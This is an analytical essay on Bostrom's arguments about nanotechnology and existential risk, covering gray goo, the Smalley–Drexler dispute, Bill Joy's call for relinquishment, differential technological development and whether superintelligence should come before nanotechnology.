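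A single assembler would be useless for making anything large. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of diamond. Self-copying solves this problem, as Drexler showed in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprinted. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms, a generous allowance, since he expected the parts to need fewer than 150 million. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also copied itself, the number would double 36 times:

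2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines in ten hours

In less than a day, they would weigh a ton.

Bostrom expected self-copying assemblers to make products very cheap, perhaps as cheap as firewood, hay or potatoes, which also come from self-copying molecular machinery. Manufacturing would become a software problem, because anyone with an assembler would need only a design, a list of instructions and some atoms that are plentiful even in dirt. Self-copying also makes assemblers dangerous, because someone with one assembler and a harmful design could soon have as many harmful machines as they wanted.

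Drexler described replicators floating in a bottle of chemicals, which would stop when the chemicals ran out. To threaten the world, a replicator would have to get raw materials outside the bottle.

### From accident to attack

Bacteria also copy themselves, but predators, competitors and shortages keep their numbers down. Bostrom saw no reason to think that such checks would contain replicators with non-biological structures and new kinds of chemistry. Drexler had written in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen, out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas quoted this passage in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*.

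This is a good reason not to rely on natural checks, but it doesn't show that they would fail. A replicator in the wild would have to find energy, digest mixed and dirty raw materials, and survive damage, and bacteria have had billions of years to get good at this. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, listed five abilities that gray goo would need: mobility, a protective shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. Anissimov (2004), in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, pointed out that simple bacteria have all five, so the combination is clearly possible. But engineers could keep a machine from becoming gray goo by leaving out any one of them.

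Anissimov, who had commented on the FAQ, also repeated an estimate of how much nanomachinery the Earth could tolerate. If the planet can absorb about 10¹⁵ watts of extra heat and each tiny robot gives off ten trillionths of a watt, people could run about 100 billion kilograms of robots. Drexler's replicators would exceed that mass in about 26 hours if they could keep doubling. The estimate is a limit on safe use and would not stop runaway machines, though that much waste heat would be easy to notice.

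Bostrom considered accidental gray goo a legitimate concern but not the main one, because fairly simple safeguards could make it extremely unlikely. In the 2002 paper, he suggested, for example, that engineers could avoid self-copying altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He also cited the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle traced from Drexler's book through years of discussion to a formal text in 1999–2000.

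Three safeguards that each fail once in ten thousand times would all fail together only once in a trillion times if their failures were independent, but in practice they might not be. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power. Engineers can build reactors that cannot destroy the planet, but the same technology also produced thousands of warheads on hair-trigger alert, with a real risk of accidental war. A military programme might similarly remove several safeguards at once. A government might even make its weapons risky on purpose to make its threats more frightening.

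Someone who wanted to destroy the world would leave out the safeguards. Bostrom thought a terrorist group, or even a "lone psychopath", might be able to annihilate life on Earth with nanotechnology. Governments can try to control nuclear weapons by watching for rare materials and large facilities, but nanotechnology would require neither. Many components of a destructive machine would also have peaceful uses, so finding them would reveal little about what their owner intended.

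The number of people with access matters as much as how malicious they are. If each group able to build such a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the total risk with ten groups is about 0.1% a year. With a thousand groups, it is nearly 10% a year, or about 39% over five years. The threat of retaliation also would not deter someone who wanted everybody to die.

Bostrom cited an argument by Mark Gubrud, who studied nanotechnology and international security, that rivalry between governments would be less stable with molecular manufacturing than with nuclear weapons. Each government would have strong reasons to keep building more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. This is plausible because the number of weapons factories could double quickly. If a country's factories doubled every three hours, a one-day lead would give it 256 times as many as its rival, which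 might therefore attack before the lead became too large. Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race had happened even though people had predicted it.

As a defence, Bostrom imagined a global immune system of nanomachines that would find and neutralise rogue replicators, the "active shields" mentioned in Yudkowsky's 1999 complaint. The weapon might come first, because an attacker needs only one working design, while the defence must work almost everywhere, even against designs its builders have never seen. Bostrom called the gap between weapon and defence a period of vulnerability, when it would be critical to keep assemblers out of the wrong hands.

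He had been gloomier in his essay *What is Transhumanism?*, first published in 1998, which survives in a version he slightly revised in 2001. He wrote that adequate defence might be impossible because offence might have "a decisive intrinsic advantage". In that case the period of vulnerability would never end, and people would have to control access to the technology forever. By 2003 he thought a defence system "appears to be possible in principle", but he did not explain why. The difference matters because his advice to deploy defences before weapons spread is useful only if effective defences can exist.

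### The same argument about disease

Bostrom also applied this reasoning to engineered pathogens. He expected genetic engineering to produce better medicines and more effective biological weapons, and to make the weapons available to more and more people. The research has peaceful uses, and scientists publish it openly. In the 2002 paper, he said it was hard to see how anyone could contain such information, however dangerous it was. He also saw no guarantee that cures and vaccines would keep pace with new threats.

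The argument is stronger when applied to engineered pathogens because it does not depend on a hypothetical machine. Microbes already copy themselves, and some have caused pandemics. Bostrom still ranked engineered pathogens below nanotechnological weapons. He suggested that nanotechnology might eventually solve the problem through better medicine, though it would bring its own hazards.

### The dispute between Smalley and Drexler

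Bostrom's case for expecting assemblers relied heavily on Drexler's calculations. In the 2003 version, he reported that, according to nanotechnology experts, there was "no published technical critique" of Drexler's arguments, and that nobody had found a significant error in *Nanosystems* in more than ten years.

Richard Smalley, a well-known critic who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had published his objections two years earlier. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would appear and answered "never". On 24 August 2001, Hal Finney posted excerpts to the extropians list and remarked that the article contained little new for anyone familiar with Smalley's criticisms. An older attack, *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), had described a "cult of Nanotechnology", but it predated *Nanosystems* and so could not address that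 book's calculations.

The experts may have meant that nobody had published a critique as detailed as Drexler's work. The claim about errors was easier to defend, and The New Atlantis (2004) still judged that no one had sustained a scientific case against him. But the absence of known errors is weak evidence that a machine would work when nobody has tried to build it.

Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. He assumed that it would need many fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would not all fit into the available space, and an atom might stay stuck to the finger holding it. Freitas and Merkle observed that these are objections to mechanically guided chemistry, not to self-copying. If Smalley was right, he had therefore ruled out most of the benefits that Bostrom expected from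 nanotechnology, as well as gray goo.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with three further letters. He said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes also work without them. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held individually. Introducing the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) explained that Smalley also feared that talk of danger would weaken public support for nanotechnology.

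Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. He asked what other chemistry, if any, Drexler had in mind. Drexler described factories with no enzymes and no roaming robots, in which conveyors would bring molecules together at precisely chosen positions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way probably made up "a very, very short list".

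Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a design he had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since chemists already knew that some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a letter of June 2004, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduced, Drexler said that he had not found a single scientist willing to endorse the claim. But Smalley's question about the list of reactions was a good one, because an assembler that could make "almost any chemically stable structure" would need a long list, and Drexler had supporting calculations but no experiments to show that one existed. Smalley was wrong, however, to infer from the lack of a working strategy that the idea could never work.

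The FAQ stated that Drexler had shown general-purpose assemblers to be consistent with the laws of chemistry. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 and gave a fair and more cautious verdict. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems would eventually be able to carry out, or how fast and accurate they would be, and it recommended experiments.

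Drexler also told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". He meant this as a reason for the United States to fund the research, but a rival government could reason the same way, which is how the arms race that worried Bostrom would begin.

### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler had already stopped seeing free-roaming assemblers as the best way to manufacture things. In June 2004, he and Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing", whose abstract appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). They argued that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory could do the same work with machines fixed in place, each making small parts that others would join into larger ones. A machine removed from the factory would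 stop working, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

Such a factory could still produce the parts for another factory, so productive capacity could grow exponentially even if no individual machine could copy itself. The FAQ had attributed low costs to the assembler's ability to make more assemblers, but abundance does not require machines that can operate and copy themselves in the wild.

Phoenix and Drexler wrote that someone could build dangerous replicators, though with great difficulty and little incentive, and that governments should prohibit them. The Institute of Physics nevertheless announced their article under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Phoenix and Drexler were more concerned about other weapons, which would be easier to make and attract more investment. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the fear of gray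 goo had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. His own book, *Engines of Creation*, was partly responsible, although Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* notes that it gave the subject only two paragraphs and a footnote.

This supports Bostrom's view that accidents were the smaller problem. It also weakens his example of the lone psychopath, who would have to design a replicator that could survive in the wild, which is much harder than misusing a desktop factory. The arms race becomes the most serious part of the argument. A government could use ordinary factories to produce huge numbers of weapons that cannot copy themselves, a possibility the FAQ covered in one sentence.

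The following month, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a government-commissioned report on nanotechnology. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on nearer problems, such as the possible toxicity of loose nanoparticles. This was sensible advice for regulators in 2004, and it doesn't contradict Bostrom's view that people should think about the dangers well before the machines exist.

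### The forecast for 2018

According to the 2003 version, well-informed people commonly guessed that someone would build the first assembler around 2018, "give or take a decade", though many thought it could take much longer. By December 2026, most of that range (2008 to 2028) had passed, and no laboratory had announced an assembler, or even a simple machine that could build a copy of itself by placing molecules mechanically.

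Bostrom had some reasons for optimism. Around the end of 2001, he told Nanotechnology Now (2001) that the field was moving "a little faster than I expected". In the 2003 version of the FAQ, he cited the billions of dollars that governments and companies were investing each year. But he admitted elsewhere in the FAQ that only a small part of this funding went to work directly relevant to assemblers, so the total was little help in predicting when they would arrive.

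He also argued, as he had in the draft of 14 August 1998, that having several possible routes made success more likely. Researchers could push atoms around with fine probes, as two IBM physicists did in 1989 when they spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They could also synthesise molecules that assembled themselves into machine parts, or adapt the machinery of living cells. If three routes each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. However, Smalley's objection applies to all three. If mechanically guided chemistry works for only a few reactions, finding another way to build the first robotic arm will not help.

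Researchers have made progress along each route without coming close to the goal. They can use probes to move and bond single atoms on carefully prepared surfaces, but only slowly. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine of about 150 atoms that they could program to produce any of four molecules. It worked in solution, and they controlled it by adding chemicals in sequence. Biochemistry has advanced furthest. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step. So far, protein design has mainly produced useful proteins, not general-purpose factories.

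Bostrom reported in 2003 that people seemed to disagree more about the feasibility and timing of superintelligence than about those of nanotechnology. Since then, AI has advanced far more quickly than nanotechnology. A superintelligence might invent an assembler, so one could still arrive soon after the forecast period ends. But anyone assessing the danger of nanotechnology would then already have to consider the danger of a superintelligence.

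### What remains without assemblers

If assemblers are never built, gray goo is impossible and no nanotechnological immune system is needed. The rest of the argument applies to any technology that spreads easily, has peaceful uses, and is easier to attack with than to defend against.

The question of natural checks has since come up in biology too. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Many of the predators and immune defences that control ordinary bacteria might not recognise them. The scientists thought that making such an organism was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Like Bostrom, they could not prove that natural checks would fail, but they had a better reason to worry. A mirror bacterium would copy a design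 that already works in the wild, whereas nobody knows whether a free-living nanomachine is possible.

Bostrom's concern about the growing number of people who could make biological weapons now affects how companies release AI. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with only basic technical training make dangerous weapons. AI could shorten the period of vulnerability by speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, but these also need testing, manufacturing and distribution, and an attacker can skip most of those steps.

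Like assemblers, AI models cost almost nothing to copy. If a company publishes a dangerous model, or a thief steals one, nobody can recall all the copies. In computer security, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find weaknesses and may repair them within days, so giving defenders early access could make a large difference. But many organisations are slow to install repairs and remain vulnerable until they do.

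## Why the FAQ opposed a ban and what it proposed instead

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy proposed the simplest precaution against technologies that are easy to copy and hard to defend against, which is not to develop them. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had worked on Unix, Java and several microprocessors, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Bostrom discussed existential risks with him while working on the 2002 paper, and they agreed about many of the dangers but disagreed about what to do.

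### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves, so one robot or microbe could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Twentieth-century weapons had required rare materials, secret information or large programmes, but Joy thought that individuals and small groups would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also expected competition to push the work forward, because companies were developing the technologies for profit.

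Joy's fears about robots went beyond weapons. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's murders criminally insane but saw some merit in this passage. He also quoted Moravec's prediction that competing robot industries would make matter, energy and space too expensive for humans. Bostrom's answer about bans did not discuss these two outcomes, neither of which requires a terrorist or an accident.

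Joy considered two proposals for escaping the dangers. One was to colonise space, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. The other was to build defences. Joy objected that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the biosphere, as the body's immune system sometimes attacks the body itself. He also claimed that defences against the other two technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats. He gave little argument for this, and vaccines are usually far safer than the diseases they prevent.

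The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The Americans had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that terrorists and hostile governments could then copy them easily. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

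Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, especially where forbidden research looked like legitimate research. Inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and people would lose some privacy and freedom. Scientists would need a strong code of ethics and the courage to report violations. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but the 1972 convention was a poor model. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

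In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that Joy wanted research in the three fields to stop "now", and he compared his own proposal with a "blanket ban". Joy was less definite. He wrote about giving up "certain" technologies without listing them, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers were careful. Some objections to his article therefore apply to a broader ban than he may have wanted, partly because he was vague.

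### The five objections

A message to the extropians list, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), reported with disappointment that most of the 85 replies to Joy's article in Wired's July issue were favourable. The list was more hostile, though Yudkowsky wrote there in February 2001 that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only his remedies were unworkable. Bostrom took a similar position in the FAQ, where he gave five objections that others had made to a ban.

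The first argument was that a worldwide ban was unrealistic. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, because it was the result of miniaturisation throughout industry. Joy's own history of the atomic bomb supports this argument. He described how the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, and how the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear weapons failed.

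Bostrom had put this objection more carefully in 2002. A partly effective ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little cheating does only a little damage. But a single breach of a ban on weapons that copy themselves could be fatal. If twenty governments could build such a weapon and each had a 95% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all would obey is only 36%. An imperfect ban could still delay the weapon, which would be valuable if a defence was on the way. Efforts to control nuclear weapons have worked better than More suggested, since only nine countries have them eight decades after the first test. But nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require rare materials, which the newer weapons would not need.

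The loss of benefits is a strong objection to giving up a whole field. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. The objection is much weaker against giving up, say, experiments that make viruses more lethal. It is also hard to reconcile with the end of Bostrom's answer, where he wrote that getting the benefits of technology in the best possible form matters less than getting them at all. By that standard, a temporary ban that prevented extinction would be well worth the delay in benefits. The same reasoning would not support a permanent ban, because people would never get the benefits.

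Bostrom also reported that the poorest people might tolerate more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. This is reasonable for risks that people take for themselves, since a dying patient may sensibly try a drug that a healthy person should refuse. But a risk of extinction also falls on people who have not agreed to it. If companies in rich countries take that risk, the poor will share it whether or not they are willing to. Bostrom also offered no evidence about what poor people wanted.

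A ban might also delay protective technologies. For example, scientists who cannot study a pathogen will find it harder to develop a vaccine. But if the ban also stopped people from making the pathogen, nobody would need that vaccine, so this objection applies mainly to natural dangers and to bans that some people evade. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of limits on how fast people scale up a new technology, suggests that delay can help, mainly because slow growth leaves time to learn whether the technology is harmful. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can also become safe as people develop laws and safeguards, which may happen more slowly once the technology is widely used. Whether delay helps therefore depends largely on whether protective research continues in the meantime.

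The last objection was that a ban would weaken those who obeyed it. Max More called unilateral relinquishment "unilateral disarmament", and Kurzweil predicted that terrorists would end up with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Whether giving up a technology weakens a country depends on the technology. The United States could safely give up biological weapons because it had other ways to deter an attack and did not need them for defence. A country that gave up assemblers while a rival developed them might be helpless. But an international ban with effective inspections would not leave it at this disadvantage, because the rival would have to stop too.

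Together, these objections make a good case against unilateral or unverified bans on whole fields, but a much weaker one against a verified, temporary ban on particular weapons, which Bostrom did not oppose.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's alternative was differential technological development, a term he introduced in the 2002 paper. Governments and researchers would try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. If a weapon would otherwise arrive in 2030 and the defence against it in 2035, bringing the defence forward three years and delaying the weapon two would close the gap, though both would still be developed.

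| Field | What Bostrom wanted to bring forward | What he wanted to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Immune systems and other defences | The spread of offensive capabilities to many independent powers |
| Biotechnology | Vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics | Biological warfare agents and ways to turn them into weapons |
| AI near or above human level | Friendly AI | Unfriendly or unreliable systems |

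The advice on biology is the most practical, because governments can fund vaccines and sensors without also funding weapons. The advice on AI is closer to a statement of the goal. Friendly and unfriendly systems might run on the same hardware and use most of the same methods, and Bostrom did not explain how to tell them apart. He also wrote that AI would pose a serious risk only when its abilities approached those of humans, and that people should promote friendly AI "at that point". But he thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days, in which case it would be far too late to start then.

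If governments could not verifiably ban a decisive military technology, Bostrom suggested making sure that countries "we regard as responsible" developed it faster than potential enemies. But every government regards itself as responsible, so if all of them followed this advice, they would start the kind of arms race he had warned about in the previous answer.

The approach also requires people to judge technologies in advance. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos raised this problem in a reply to Joy, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He observed that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to decide beforehand which technologies to give up. Bostrom's proposal has the same difficulty, but mistakes would usually do less harm. Funding an unnecessary vaccine wastes some money, but banning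 a harmless field could mean losing all its benefits.

Differential development also assumes that people can influence the order of inventions. Brown and Duguid (2001) complained in *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy, that the "tunnel vision" of most technological prophecy makes a future driven by technology seem unavoidable. People still argue about this. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people should reject total technological determinism and that differential development is achievable. Bostrom took a position between these two, thinking it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to change when it arrived and what arrived before it. This is plausible because a few years' difference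 in funding can decide which of two possible inventions comes first.

### Defence that also helps attackers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version of the idea in *d/acc* (2025). The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that help people defend themselves, partly because he fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. He emphasises decentralisation, whereas Bostrom relied more on responsible governments in the FAQ.

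*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to who should have access to a technology. It recommends spreading technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Its assessment of AI is pessimistic. A cure may take much longer to develop than an engineered pathogen, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids sometimes leave software flaws unfixed for years or decades because they cannot interrupt the service or the developer has gone out of business.

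Many technologies do not fit neatly into either group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as the people who repair them, so defensive work may shift the balance unpredictably. Bostrom briefly considered such cases in 2002, when he wrote that advances helping both sides equally were neutral from a security perspective. But such advances may still favour one side where attack is easier than defence.

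One response is to control who gets a technology first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have. Depending on the risk, developers could promote access to a capability, manage it, or deny it by default. This is easier than inventing a tool that only defenders can use, but it works only if developers can identify the defenders and prevent leaks.

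*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on light regulation and faster defence, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If four defences each have an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all four work is only 66%. The paper accepts that faster defence could still prevent some disasters. That is a good reason to pursue it, but it does not make restrictions unnecessary, and Bostrom never said that it did.

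### The restrictions Bostrom accepted

Bostrom had put more emphasis on politics in 1998. In his draft of 25 July, he expected engineers to overcome the technical obstacles sooner or later and wrote that "the really tricky part will be political". He thought survival might depend on enforced international agreements against hostile military uses, but he did not suggest giving up research. Even if the agreements only delayed such uses until defences existed, they would be an example of what he later called differential development.

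By 2003, international cooperation was one of several measures Bostrom recommended. He mentioned it near the end of a paragraph about superintelligence and other helpful technologies, with the words "needless to say". But his plan still depended on cooperation, because the plan required keeping assemblers from spreading, delaying biological weapons and preventing unreliable AI systems, and no country could do all this alone.

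He also did not rule out bans, noting that changes in international relations or surveillance technology could make a ban that was unrealistic in 2003 verifiable and enforceable later. Surveillance was one of the technologies he wanted people to pursue vigorously, because it could help governments enforce "necessary regulation". In the 2002 paper, he had written that regulation of assemblers might combine temporary but effective limits on their use with thorough monitoring.

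This is close to Joy's inspections and has many of the same drawbacks. Joy warned his readers that they would lose some privacy and freedom, but the FAQ's answer about bans contains no such warning. In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom acknowledged that dictators could use surveillance and hoped that citizens would be able to watch the agencies that watched them. If they could not, stronger surveillance could help a government establish permanent control over everyone else, which he counted as an existential disaster.

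Kurzweil also accepted some relinquishment, provided it was "fine-grained". He supported a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and described a design in which each machine had to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. He took some comfort from the limited harm done by computer viruses, which he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But people had improved their defences against viruses by learning from earlier attacks, and they could not learn from a fatal attack.

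### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom recommended promoting superintelligence as a way to reduce other risks. He thought it could advise people on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, including defences. He preferred that it arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer but not vice versa.

Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2003 ethics paper. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing an existential disaster and superintelligence has a 20% chance. The total risk would be 28% if nanotechnology came first, and 20% if superintelligence came first and its success removed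 the danger from nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology first: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of survival

Superintelligence first: 80% chance of survival

The second order is better by eight percentage points, but only if developing superintelligence sooner does not make it more dangerous. If developing it sooner raises its risk from 20% to 28%, the two orders are equally risky, and above 28%, waiting is better. This break-even point also depends on how much danger superintelligence removes. If the risk from nanotechnology is 1%, the break-even point is 20.8%. If superintelligence only halves the original 10% risk, it is about 24%.

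The comparison is more favourable to superintelligence if it would also prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters, as Bostrom hoped. But the comparison ignores the chance that the risk from superintelligence might fall if people spent the extra years working out how to give a machine friendly goals. Nanotechnology could raise that risk by providing faster computers, which might make it easier to build a superintelligence carelessly. Bostrom also mentioned in 2002 that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which would be a reason to develop nanotechnology first if uploads were a safer route to superintelligence.

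Bostrom called superintelligence "especially worth promoting", which seems to conflict with the FAQ's previous answer. There he had listed AI among the technologies with especially serious risks and warned that a superintelligence could cause human extinction. Both can be true if people cannot avoid the danger. If they must face the risks of both superintelligence and other technologies, it may be sensible to develop superintelligence first, because it could help them with the remaining risks. But if they could avoid all of these risks, that help alone would not justify developing superintelligence.

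The argument therefore depends on whether superintelligence is unavoidable. Bostrom wrote in the 2002 paper that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and in the ethics paper that they would probably have to take the gamble one day. He left this premise out of the FAQ, where readers most needed it. He also left out the ethics paper's condition that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Care and speed conflict whenever taking care takes time, and the calculation shows how great the drawbacks of speed can be before it stops being worthwhile.

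He also expected superintelligence to help by shortening the gap between weapon and defence. If it made all work on nanotechnology ten times faster, a five-year gap would shrink to six months. But legislatures and inspectors might not work any faster, so people would have less time to respond if something went wrong in those six months.

AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology, the order Bostrom preferred, though companies did not choose that order to prevent nanotechnological war. Anyone who now uses his argument to justify rapid AI development has to show that speed would remove more danger than it adds. This has become harder to show because assemblers were not developed on schedule.

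### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom ended the answer with the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, which he defined as a reasonably broad realisation of humanity's potential. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of a good future, another has an 80% chance of a spectacular one, and both otherwise end in disaster. The rule favours the first plan, even if the spectacular future would be twice as good.

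The 2002 paper calls this rule Maxipok and contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Maximin gives no useful guidance here because extinction remains possible whatever people do. Bostrom joked that following it would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok can guide choices because some actions make extinction less likely than others.

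The rule counts against permanently banning technologies that people need to realise their potential, but it supports a temporary ban that would reduce the total risk, so it does not settle the argument about bans. It even supports a very long delay for a tiny reduction in risk, however many people would die in the meantime. Bostrom was right to call it a rule of thumb and to acknowledge in the 2002 paper that there are other moral objectives.

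His later FAQ on existential risk, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, justifies the rule with a calculation. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. Preventing a one-in-100-million chance of losing them would be worth 100 million lives on average. The page gives ten billion, a hundred times too high, but the correct figure is still enormous. The calculation assumes that lives that might never begin count as much as lives people could save today, which many philosophers reject.

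The later FAQ still opposes stopping technological progress, but its answer is more modest than the 2003 one and easier to defend. It repeats three of the earlier reasons: some technologies offer protection, an attempt to stop progress would probably fail, and unilateral relinquishment could increase the danger. It adds that permanently failing to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, that people may have goals besides reducing existential risk, and that there are more cost-effective ways to reduce it. The argument about poor people's tolerance for risk and the recommendation to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology are gone. The answer accepts that it makes sense to stop or delay some technologies, such as biological weapons, and calls choosing the best technology policy "a difficult problem".

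More's alternative gives greater weight to the freedom to innovate. In his reply to Joy, More had written that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. In 2004, *The Proactionary Principle* offered a general rule to replace the precautionary principle. Strong versions of the precautionary principle require the supporters of a new technology to show that it is safe, whereas More placed the burden of proof on people who wanted to restrict it. He argued that regulators often ignored the dangers of nature and the harm that restrictions could do, and that such regulators would have prevented electricity and X-rays had they been in charge early on.

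In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that the precautionary principle was right in so far as it meant acting on one's best estimate of a risk, but that rules about the burden of proof could easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

More's principle works reasonably well for products such as pesticides, where people can try something, observe the harm and correct it. It works badly for existential risks because it gives known and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. No existential disaster from new technology has happened, so all such risks are hypothetical. More also wanted regulators to choose the measure with the highest expected value, which can conflict with putting proven threats first. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a regulator comparing expected deaths would deal with it before a hazard that is certain to kill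 one million. A regulator who gave priority to certain threats would do the opposite.

In November 2005, More circulated *The Proactionary Principle*, a longer version with ten parts. He now addressed people who developed technologies as well as those who restricted them, and asked decision-makers to listen to everyone affected and to revisit their decisions later. But he kept the burden of proof and the priority for proven threats. Revisiting a decision is good advice when a mistake is reversible, but Bostrom argued for treating existential risks separately because some mistakes cannot be reversed.

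## The cost of delay and the case to be made before launch

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people die before treatments reach them. In the 2003 version's answer about ethical standards, Bostrom wrote that 150,000 people die every day, so a week's delay in life-extending technology "equals one million avoidable premature deaths". He advised people who argue for bans or moratoria to consider that figure carefully. Two answers later, he wrote that before anyone runs a superintelligence, its builders "should be required to make a strong case" that doing so is safer than the alternatives. This requirement may be a reason to wait, and Bostrom did not explain how it fits with his argument against delay.

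### A million lives a week

The arithmetic is right, since 150,000 × 7 = 1.05 million. The word "avoidable" is harder to defend. Slowing ageing would not prevent murders or car crashes, and many of the children who die each day have infections that doctors already know how to treat. By a common estimate, ageing causes about two thirds of deaths, so a week's delay would still mean around 700,000 deaths.

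A week's delay in research also does not necessarily delay treatment by a week. When one laboratory stops work for a week, patients wait an extra week only if everyone else has to wait for its results. A moratorium on one technique might delay life extension by the moratorium's full length, by a small part of it, or not at all.

Bostrom added that new treatments would probably reach some people long before they reached everyone, and he saw this as a further reason to hurry. But if a treatment takes thirty years to spread around the world, starting a week earlier moves the whole process forward by a week. That prevents about one week's deaths, the same as if everyone got the treatment at once. It prevents fewer only if some people never get the treatment.

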